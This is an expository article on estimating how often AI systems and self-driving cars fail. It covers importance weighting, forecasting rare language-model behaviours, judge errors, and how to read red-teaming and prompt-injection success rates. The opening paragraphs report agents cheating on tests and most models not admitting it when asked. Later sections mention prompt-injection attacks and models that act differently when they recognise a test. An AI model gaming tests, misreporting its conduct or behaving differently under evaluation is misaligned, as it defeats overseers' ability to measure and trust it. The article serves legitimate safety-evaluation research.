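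Telling agents not to cheat often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. Two earlier models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less often on a matched set of four tasks, even after they had found the planted clue, but GPT-5 still cheated on 95% of the photograph tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI found the same behavior in its own hacking tests, where all five leading models cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

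These tests observe agents after training, so they are only indirect evidence of what training did. The results also depend heavily on the setting. Phan and colleagues found that cheating at chess fell sharply when they changed one sentence of the prompt to ask the agent to show its ability against other players instead of beating the best chess programs. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases when run with its maker's own software and in 97% with a general-purpose alternative. The rates describe how agents act when researchers leave them an opportunity to cheat, but no outside attacker helped the agents find it.

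Developers can reduce the danger by having people correct the grader during training, though Gleave's group warns that the model may exploit new errors faster than people can fix them. Developers can also keep some tests out of training and use them only to check the finished model. According to the essay, these tests are at lower risk because the model gets no reward for fooling them. But if a developer keeps changing the training run until the tests come out well, the tests start to guide the search too.

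## How often the failure occurs when nobody searches for it

A failure that an automated adversary finds can also harm people by accident if ordinary use produces it. The adversary's success rate doesn't show how often that happens. KataGo lost 97% of its games to the cyclic adversary, but Wu estimates that large rings of stones in real danger of capture arise in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games. To estimate the harm from ordinary use, a tester needs to know how much more often the dangerous situation arises in the test than in ordinary use.

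### Weighting each failure

Write *P*(*x*) for the probability of a situation *x* in the world and *q*(*x*) for its probability in the test. Each failure then counts as

*w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

of a failure. The sum of these weights, divided by the number of tests, estimates the natural failure rate. Statisticians call this importance weighting or importance sampling.

In an invented example, a simulated driver cuts in front of a self-driving car with probability 0.2 per encounter, while real drivers do so with probability 0.0001. In 10,000 tests the car crashes 50 times, always after a cut-in. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005, so the natural rate is

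50 × 0.0005 / 10,000 = 0.0000025

per encounter, or 25 crashes in ten million encounters. The same figure follows from simpler reasoning. About 2,000 of the tests included a cut-in and 50 of those ended in a crash, which is 2.5%, and 2.5% of 0.0001 is 0.0000025. In natural traffic, the tester would have needed about 20 million encounters to see 50 crashes.

The estimate is only as accurate as the figure for how often real drivers cut in. If they cut in twice as often as the tester believes, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and more tests won't reveal the mistake. The tests must also include every situation that could lead to a crash. If the simulated driver never brakes suddenly, the estimate will leave out crashes caused by sudden braking, however the results are weighted.

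Even situations that the test includes may be sampled too little. In the example, about 8,000 tests had no cut-in and no crash. That is too few to rule out a crash rate of one in 2,700 from other causes, which would be 150 times the estimated 25 in ten million. The estimate is therefore good for crashes after cut-ins, but not for all crashes.

### Self-driving cars

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used importance weighting with trained adversarial drivers. They built simulated traffic from data on real driving, then trained a neural network to decide when one nearby car should make a dangerous move. The other cars kept driving as people do, and so did the chosen car most of the time. A test drive involves many decisions, so its weight is a product with one factor for each time step:

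*w* = product over all steps *t* of *P*(*u*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / *q*(*u*ₜ | *s*ₜ),

where *s*ₜ is the traffic situation at step *t* and *u*ₜ is what the surrounding cars do next.

Most moments in traffic are harmless, and data from them can obscure what little a network could learn from the dangerous ones. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the harmless moments, more than 99% of the total, from the training data.

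On a simulated two-lane highway, the car under test crashed in 0.32% of drives among the trained traffic, about 20,000 times its rate in natural traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed within the precision of the measurements. The types of crash, the speed differences at impact and the near misses also matched. The researchers simulated 234 million drives in natural traffic, but these produced only about 37 crashes, so the check on the overall rate is good to within about a third, and the checks on single types of crash are weaker.

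Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in natural traffic and about 91,000 in the trained traffic, 2,100 times fewer. This reduction is smaller than the 20,000-fold rise in crashes because the crashes are weighted unequally, which makes the estimate noisier. The same trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving program, about a thousand times faster than natural testing.

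Feng and colleagues then tested a real car on two test tracks among simulated vehicles. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, whereas testing in natural traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. Nobody could run that many physical tests, so these two estimates can't be checked against a rate measured in natural traffic. The simulation also varied only the traffic and the road layout, so a car that fails in heavy rain could have passed.

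The number of failures an adversary causes can be a misleading measure of how well it works. In one of their experiments, they let the adversary learn from the drives it was steering. Crashes became much more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the natural crash rate was too low.

### Why optimising gives no weights

Most of the adversaries described so far were built to make a system fail, and they keep whichever input does so best. Such a search has no useful *q*(*x*). If we treat its final input as having probability 1, the weight equals *P*(*x*), the chance that a user sends exactly that input. For a 20-word prompt in which each word had a natural chance of 1 in 50, the weight would be about 1 in 10³⁴. But this leaves out all the similar prompts that would cause the same failure. There may be none, or the failure may affect every question on a popular topic, so the search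 shows that the failure exists but not how common it is.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, make the same criticism of automated red teaming. They show that a search can keep track of probability if it records how selective each step was. Their program draws prompts from a fixed distribution, keeps a set fraction of them that produced the worst behaviour, and generates more prompts from that part of the distribution. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and half the prompts pass the danger threshold after three rounds, the probability of passing it is

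0.1³ × 0.5 = 0.0005.

Eshra and colleagues used this to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power. They tested ten open models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 queries per estimate. But their prompts are strings of word fragments that a random process picks with the help of a second language model, and the estimates changed considerably when they replaced that second model. Eshra and colleagues say the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for predicting how often users will see the behaviour.

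### Forecasting from a small sample

Even a developer who can collect realistic queries may test only a thousand of them, while the released model may receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast failures at the larger scale from the smaller test. They first estimate *f*(*x*), the chance that the model misbehaves on a given query *x*, for each query in the test. A query that has so far produced only refusals might still make the model misbehave once in a thousand tries.

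The more queries a model receives, the higher the worst *f*(*x*) among them is likely to be. Jones and colleagues found that it rises in a regular way. If *p* is the value for the worst of *n* queries, then approximately

−log *p* = *C* / *n*ᵃ,

where *C* and *a* are constants that they fit to the ten worst queries in the test. Suppose that the worst of 100 queries succeeds with probability 10⁻⁴ and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, or by a quarter, and it will shrink by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is then 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 2% for the worst of 100,000.

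Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake.

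Most of these figures are for the chance that the model writes one particular sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would succeed in more than half of its tries.

The risk from many slightly risky queries can also add up, as it does with repeated attacks. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, even though no single query would look like a problem.

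The forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the ones in the test. In the experiments on dangerous substances, a language model wrote all the queries, which were designed to extract instructions. The forecasts therefore describe a large number of attackers who don't learn from their failures, rather than ordinary users or attackers who adapt. Jones and colleagues accept this limit, but point out that an optimiser searching for the worst prompt may find a failure too rare ever to come up, or miss a common one because it searched the wrong kind of input.

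### Rare answers to a single question

Estimating *f*(*x*) by asking the same question repeatedly is slow when failures are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues asked five small open models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

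To get such estimates more cheaply, Angell and colleagues applied importance weighting to the model's answers. They altered the model's internal activity to make it refuse less often and collected answers from this unsafe version. They then weighted each harmful answer by

(probability that the original model writes it) / (probability that the unsafe version writes it).

This gave about the same results as plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but the method needs white-box access. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, so they don't have to build an unsafe version. They spend more of the budget on half-written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, but they too rely on signals from inside the model.

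The smallest estimates are hard to check. Angell and colleagues report some as low as five in a trillion, which 10,000 plain samples can't confirm. Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that such methods become unreliable for the rarest events and sometimes return zero.

Rewording a question changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer far more than a better estimator could. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each question 25 times, without trying to make the paraphrases more effective. Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes as originally worded, but a 28% chance with the worst paraphrase. For another question, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero with the original wording and 14% with a paraphrase. The exact figure for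 a single prompt that a search found or a tester wrote is therefore a poor guide to how the model responds to people who ask the same thing in their own words.

### From a found prompt to ordinary users

A kind of prompt adds to the ordinary failure rate in proportion to how often users write it. Recent searches measure how often models fail on such prompts much better than they measure how often users write them. In 2025 Transluce, a non-profit AI research group, trained agents to write realistic prompts that bring out a specified behaviour. The agents found models that encouraged self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. According to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the search relied on a lower bound for how often, and how strongly, a model's responses show the behaviour. The bound is useful because a behaviour may be too rare to show up in a few samples, but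 it does not measure how many people write such prompts.

Transluce's 2026 catalogue, *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues), has the same limitation. It contains more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, answered in Russian when asked an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. When the researchers sampled many new responses to the prompts they had found, the behaviours appeared at rates from 1% to nearly 100%. These rates apply only to prompts that a search had picked out. The researchers also had to correct the program that judged the answers, because searches exploit gaps in its instructions. An early version counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm.

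*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring both the share and the failure rate by searching for categories of query instead of single prompts. A category might be "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." One model, trained on real conversations, writes realistic queries that fit the category, and another scores how badly the answers break a principle such as not being sexist. The search looks for categories with high average scores. For example, questions about the future of technology were much more likely to produce claims that AI will rule humanity if they were in Chinese and asked for an ordered list.

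A developer can count how many real queries fall into such a category, but can't do this for a unique string of text. If one query in 100,000 fell into the category and 20% of the answers broke the principle, a service with a billion queries a day would produce 2,000 bad answers in that time. Rahn and colleagues don't supply that count, and their search favours categories with bad answers, so somebody still has to check how much traffic each one covers.

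### Replaying real conversations

A company with records of real use can estimate the ordinary failure rate without an adversary. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, keeps the beginning of each one and has the new model write the next response. Every conversation has a weight of 1 because the test draws from the distribution that the developer cares about, or at least from an earlier version of it.

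OpenAI researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 to forecast how often AI models would fail. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, the simulation would give 15 or about 7. The worst errors were around tenfold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time.

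Models can often recognise an artificial test, which affects any failure rate measured in one. Replaying reduces this problem too. Anthropic notes that an audit's findings are relevant to real use only if a similar situation could plausibly arise there and the model would act the same way outside the audit. An importance weight corrects for how often a situation occurs, but not for a model that behaves differently when it notices a test.

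Replaying conversations works least well for the rarest failures, as Eshra and colleagues point out. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million responses would probably not appear in 1.3 million conversations, yet a service that gives a billion responses a day would produce it about 100 times daily. A targeted search is most useful for these failures. If it finds a category of query that causes the behaviour, the developer can look for that category in a much larger set of records without generating an answer to every query.

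### Do compiler bugs found by fuzzing matter?

Software engineers have argued for longer than AI researchers about whether failures found only by automated testing matter. Fuzzers, programs that generate random or randomly altered test inputs, have found hundreds of bugs in widely used compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions a computer can run. Some of these bugs make the compiler produce a wrong translation without warning. Critics object that no human would write the strange code that triggers the bugs, while others consider every such bug a serious failure waiting to happen.

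In *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs*, Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied how such bugs affect real software, using Clang/LLVM, a mature and popular compiler. They compared 27 wrong-translation bugs that fuzzers had found and developers had since fixed with 10 that users had reported and 8 from a project that proves parts of the compiler correct. They compiled 309 software packages, totalling ten million lines of code, with versions of the compiler from just before and just after each fix. For each bug and package, they checked whether the compiler reached the faulty code, whether the fault could have been triggered, whether the translated program changed, and whether the package then failed its own tests.

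| | Fuzzer-found bugs | User-reported bugs | Bugs found by proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bugs | 27 | 10 | 8 |
| Compilations that reached the faulty code | 70% | 65% | 43% |
| Compilations that may have triggered the fault | 28% | 19% | 13% |
| Compilations that produced a different program | 6% | 2% | 7% |
| Bugs that changed at least one package | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Test failures in the 309 packages | 1 | 1 | 0 |

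Nearly half of the fuzzer-found bugs changed at least one real program, but almost none of the changes had a visible effect. Across more than 8,000 compilations, the only test failure was in zsh, a command-line program. An extra experiment with the database SQLite, which has unusually thorough tests, produced one more failure, but the bug had damaged the test code instead of the database. The researchers examined some of the changed programs by hand and found that the differences either had no effect or would matter only in very specific circumstances.

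The critics were therefore right that these bugs seldom matter, but wrong about why. Every user-reported bug had affected somebody's real code, yet those bugs did no more damage to other programs than the fuzzer-found ones. Marcozzi and colleagues suggest that developers of a mature compiler have already fixed the bugs that common code triggers, so the remaining bugs affect only unusual code, however people find them. If that is right, the result may not apply to a new compiler, or to an AI model that its developer replaces every few months.

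The samples are small, and two of the 27 fuzzer-found bugs account for 329 of the 477 compilations that produced a different program. The packages' own tests are also an imperfect substitute for real use. In a sample the researchers checked, the typical test suite ran only 47% of the package's code. But developers' judgement wasn't a better guide. The bugs they had marked as serious enough to delay a release changed programs in 0.8% of compilations, compared with 6% for bugs they had marked as normal.

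Marcozzi and colleagues measured the accidental effects of bugs and did not consider security. One of their fuzzer-found bugs, number 15940, did not change any of the packages they compiled, but other researchers had already used it to build a demonstration backdoor, a hidden way into a program for an attacker who knows about it. Importance weighting would make this bug look almost harmless, because the natural probability *P*(*x*) describes programmers who aren't trying to trigger it.

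Publishing a failure can also change *P*(*x*). Hardly anyone would type a long jailbreak prompt by chance, but thousands may paste it once it is on a forum. An estimate of the failure rate from before publication will then be far too low, and the developer has to measure the rate again.

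## What a red-teaming result can prove

A developer who retests a system after a jailbreak becomes public usually publishes an attack success rate. Readers compare it with the previous rate, or with a competitor's, and conclude that one system is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this inference to judging a new drug. If 65% of patients on the new drug survived a trial and 40% of those on the old one did, those figures describe the patients in the trial. To call the new drug better, doctors also have to show that the result holds for other patients and that survival is the right thing to measure. Nobody would accept the comparison if the researchers had counted survival after two years for the new drug and after three years for the old one, but mismatches like this are common in red teaming.

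### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its quantity.

To say what the quantity is, testers need a formal threat model with three parts:

- a success criterion, which settles for any request and answer whether the attack worked
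- a distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests matter and how much weight each one gets
- conditions, which cover what the attacker knows, may do and may spend

A red-teaming test approximates the probability that an attacker working under these conditions achieves a goal drawn at random from the distribution. It uses a list of sample requests instead of the distribution and a judge instead of the success criterion.

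The choice of goals can matter a lot. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. With 15 tries, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time overall. The rate was 4.1% when the agent operated a computer through its screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools. A customer who wants the agent only to operate a computer this way should use the 4.1% rate.

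A precise success criterion can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that testers could define an unsafe answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

A high success rate is also poor evidence that a model is unsafe when the sample requests don't match the goals. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were meant to break AI companies' rules, and found that models answered between 31% and 52% of them without any jailbreak. But one request is for an explanation of how adult websites' paid subscriptions work, which a model can give without breaking the rules on any reasonable reading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

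### Repeated tries

Huang and colleagues reported that their new attack succeeded on 89% of goals, while an established attack managed 31%. The new attack drew 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The established attack got one answer per request. If a single answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is

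1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%.

The two percentages therefore estimate different quantities, and the gap between them doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have scored 392 of the attempts the established attack made while refining its final version.

Huang and colleagues concluded that models are more vulnerable under certain settings, including ones that make their answers more varied. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with the same 100 requests. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% under all but the most extreme settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose.

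Two settings can have the same success rate on one try and very different rates after many. Suppose that under one setting, two requests in ten always succeed and the other eight never do, while under another, each of the ten succeeds a fifth of the time. With one try per request, the expected success rate is 20% under both. If each request is tried 49 times and one success is enough, the rate stays at 20% under the first setting and rises to almost 100% under the second.

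Repetition alone can look like a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, each with about 50 tries per request, to a baseline in which they asked the plain request once. When Chouldechova and colleagues asked one of the safest models in that study the plain requests 50 times each, it gave a harmful answer at least once for 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on this model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that anyone who presents a new attack should first show that it beats plain repetition.

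The formula for independent tries can also overestimate how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a prompt injection attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. If the tries had been independent and every case equally hard, the rate would have passed 99% by the 24th try. In some cases, attacks evidently keep failing even after many tries, so testers have to measure the 200-try rate rather than calculate it from the single-try rate.

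### Errors by the judge

The judge is usually a language model or a simple program, and it makes mistakes. Let *α* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *u* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate will then be, on average,

*t* · *α* + *u* · (1 − *α*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed against two systems exactly half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of the real successes against the first system and wrongly counts 16% of the failures, while for the second system the figures are 90% and 30%:

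0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

A reader would conclude that the first system is safer, although the only difference is in how the judge handles its answers.

Judges treat systems differently. One group of researchers found that both its judges often marked a safe behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 as harmful, while such errors were rare for other models. Language models that act as judges also tend to favour their own output. The verdict can also depend on which part of an answer the judge reads. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) warns that anyone checking its verdicts must read whole answers, because an answer that opens with a refusal may later appear to comply.

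False alarms matter most when real successes are rare, as they now are for the best-defended models. Suppose attacks succeed once in 1,000 tries, and the judge catches every success but also wrongly flags 1% of the failures. The measured rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and ten of every eleven reported successes will be false alarms. People can check a small number of reported successes by hand, as Rajeev and colleagues did with CatAttack, confirming just under half.

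If testers know *t* and *u* for each system, they can work backwards to the true rate:

*α* = (measured rate − *u*) / (*t* − *u*).

For the second system above, this gives the correct value, (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. But testers first need people to grade a sample of answers from every system, and preferably from every attack, because some attacks produce garbled answers that judges mistake for harmful ones. Few published studies report how well the judge did on each system.

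### How far a result should change the odds

Even a perfectly measured success may be weak evidence that a system is unsafe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats a test result as evidence for choosing between two hypotheses, that a system's risk is elevated ("unsafe") or acceptable ("safe"). By Bayes' rule,

odds after the test = odds before × P(result, if unsafe) / P(result, if safe).

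The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Its base-2 logarithm, ignoring the sign, is the strength of the evidence in bits, so one bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds.

If an adversary breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, its success has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, or 3.17 bits. If another breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, its success has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.85 ≈ 1.06, or 0.08 bits. Both break unsafe systems at the same rate, but only the first one's success is much evidence that the system is unsafe. Kaur calculates the bits for clean results, in which the adversary fails, and the same rates give the figures for successes.

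| Adversary | Result | Likelihood ratio | Bits | Chance that the system is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks 90% of unsafe and 10% of safe systems | success | 9 | 3.17 | 90% |
| Breaks 90% of unsafe and 10% of safe systems | failure | 0.11 | 3.17 | 10% |
| Breaks 90% of unsafe and 85% of safe systems | success | 1.06 | 0.08 | 51% |
| Breaks 90% of unsafe and 85% of safe systems | failure | 0.67 | 0.58 | 40% |

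If an adversary breaks nearly every system, its failures are stronger evidence than its successes, though even a failure is only modest evidence of safety. If it breaks every system, a success has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that a system is safe. Fine-tuned adversaries came close to this in Go, where they beat every defended network that Tseng and colleagues tested.

Limiting an adversary's budget can make its results more informative. An AISI expert jailbroke one model in ten minutes and a newer one in about seven hours. Given a day for each, the expert would have broken both, so the result would not have distinguished them. A one-hour limit would have, because the expert would have broken only the first model.

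Even when a successful attack doesn't help distinguish one system from another, it shows that the failure exists. Kaur treats whether a system can produce the harmful output under any method as a separate question. If the tester would report a reproducible failure by mistake with probability *ε*, a reported failure has a likelihood ratio of about 1/*ε*, assuming that the search would have found a real one. With a 1% chance of such a mistake, the ratio is 100, or 6.6 bits. Kaur warns against comparing this figure with the bits from a clean test to argue that failures always count for more, since the two answer different questions. One real failure is enough to refute a claim that a system will never do something. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt red teaming that looks only for examples of bad behaviour, since it doesn't try to measure a rate.

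The rates in these examples are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real adversary. To estimate how often an adversary breaks unsafe systems, testers need a positive control, a system already known to have the weakness. Companies routinely build suitable models, according to Kaur, but almost never report how often their red team succeeds against them. It is harder to estimate how often the adversary breaks safe systems, because somebody first has to show that a system is safe. Sorting systems into safe and unsafe is a simplification, since most real systems fall in between.

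### What a clean result shows

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers all of them safely, its true failure rate *p* on prompts of this kind could still be above zero. A model with failure rate *p* passes all 520 with probability (1 − *p*)⁵²⁰, and this falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) ≈ 0.57%.

With 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut that two medical statisticians described in 1983. Kaur says the mathematics is elementary and claims only the conclusions about test design as new.

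A bound of one in 174 is reassuring about common failures but nearly useless for rare ones. The last column of this table compares a model with the stated failure rate to one that fails half as often.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result with 520 prompts | Chance of a clean result with 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a clean result to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | almost 0 | 458 |
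| 0.1% | 59.4% | almost 0 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 36.8% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 90.5% | 460,514 |

Kaur uses such figures to argue against critics who call safety benchmarks worthless. When the question is whether a model fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, a clean result on 520 prompts gives 3.78 bits of evidence for the lower rate. A result with one failure still gives 2.77 bits for the lower rate, because a model would fail about five times in 520 prompts at the higher rate and two or three times at the lower. When the rates in question are 0.1% and 0.05%, one failure gives 0.63 bits for the higher rate, while a clean result gives only 0.38 bits for the lower.

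Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data than bounding a single model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model. With 400 per model, the number in HarmBench, the chance is 19%.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but test lists often contain many variants of the same request. If a list of *n* prompts has families of *m* variants, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family, it provides roughly as much information as

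*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*)

independent prompts. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 153.

The bound also covers only requests like those on the list. Estimating natural failure rates requires the kind of weighting used for self-driving cars. Kaur found that prompts in two safety benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' questions. Those questions came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle this.

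### One campaign is one trial

An adaptive attacker, human or machine, chooses each prompt based on how the system answered the earlier ones. The prompts are therefore not independent tests, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no knowledge of the first attempt. Kaur thinks counting each prompt as a trial is the most likely way for testers to misuse these formulas in their own favour.

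The strength of a safety claim can depend heavily on whether testers count prompts or campaigns. If they send 6,500 prompts without success and treat them as independent, they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate per prompt is below 0.05%. If they count the same work as one campaign, they can claim with the same confidence only that the chance of another campaign succeeding is below 95%. Eight campaigns without a success lower that bound to 31%.

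A single red-teaming campaign can provide strong evidence if it separates safe systems from unsafe ones. If an adversary breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, and unsafe systems fail on 0.1% of benchmark prompts and safe ones on 0.05%, then one clean result from that adversary is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts. Three such results shift the odds more than a hundredfold. Finding a better adversary may therefore be a much faster way to gain evidence about rare failures than adding prompts to a weak benchmark.

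This advantage depends on the model behaving the same way in the test as elsewhere. If the model recognises the test and acts more safely, an adversary that reliably broke the positive control may fail against it only because of that change in behaviour. A clean result is then weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

### What developers publish

In a preliminary review, Kaur examined nine public documents, dated from 2023 to May 2025, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The documents gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials for only one result. They did not give the information on dependence that a reader needs to interpret any of the results.

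Exact test results can still leave out the failure rate that users would face. Anthropic's 2023 document on Claude 2 reported a harmful answer for 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09% with 95% confidence. But the testers had drawn five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the document did not give the number of harmful answers, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often a user would receive one.

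Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 is much more informative. It describes several tests, some run by the outside firms Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan.

| Test | Attacker | Size of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hacking test | language model, told when the safeguards block it | up to 400 calls per attempt, eight runs per model | about as robust as Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | red team | about 74 hours, more than 6,500 requests | 11 candidate breaks, no working attack from Fable 5.1 alone |
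| 10a Labs | automated and manual prompts | more than 6,700 prompts | no output that an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan, harmful and dual-use questions | trained attacking program | 200 questions | useful answers to 2 |
| Gray Swan, prompt injection | attacks from public contests | 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios | 0.1% with one try, 0.7% with 10, 1.0% with 15 |

In the internal test, an automatic check confirms whether the attacker reached a concrete goal, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of an answer. The Trajectory Labs result depends much more on the success criterion. On review, one of the 11 candidate breaks was something Anthropic's rules allow. The other ten consisted of requests that were each permissible, and six of those produced no working attack. The remaining four produced working attacks, but only with help from a second, less capable model. The number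 of breaks is therefore 11, 10, 4 or 0, depending on who decides what counts and whether the attacker may use other tools. Real attackers can use other tools, which is a reason to take the four seriously. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own, but testing this requires a comparison of the kind Vaccaro and colleagues propose.

In the card's prompt injection test, Fable 5.1 followed the hidden instructions in 4 of 5,471 runs. In another 1,653 runs, safeguards passed the request to an older model, which followed the hidden instructions once. Anthropic concludes that passing requests to the older model does not reduce robustness. The two rates are close, at 0.07% and 0.06%, but if the runs were independent, the older model's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.002% to 0.34%. Readers can calculate this range only because the card reports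 the number of runs. The uncertainty is larger still because all the runs come from 37 scenarios. If the runs are evenly spread across scenarios and the correlation within a scenario is just 0.01, the 7,124 runs are equivalent to about 2,400 independent ones.

Other figures in the card are harder to reconcile. It gives a one-try success rate of 0.6% against the earlier Fable 5, but also per-run rates of 1.13% and 1.43% for the same model, depending on whether the older model stepped in. The averages presumably use different weights.

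Comparisons with other companies' models need even more care. On the same test, the strongest competitor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% with 15 tries, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. Anthropic says that its models ran with their standard blocking filters on and that, as far as it knows, the others ran as publicly available, with or without extra safeguards. It leaves out models that the contestants had attacked directly, since attacks tailored to a model make it look worse. That rule is sensible, but it means the published rates measure how well attacks transfer. Someone who develops an attack specifically for Fable 5.1 may do better, which is why the card also includes tests with adaptive attackers. In some of those tests, the attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets many tries. Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive because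 real attackers usually have neither advantage.

Outside researchers face the same difficulty when they compare versions of a model. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* used different attacking models against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and cautions that a stronger attacker would raise the newer model's measured rate for reasons unrelated to the model. The gap between the two was sixteenfold for one family of attacks and zero for another once the researchers left out empty answers, so no single number could summarise the comparison fairly.

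OpenAI reports that its model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement if the tests were the same. The margin of error for Astra's refusal rate would be about 5.5 percentage points with 100 independent requests and about half a point with 10,000.

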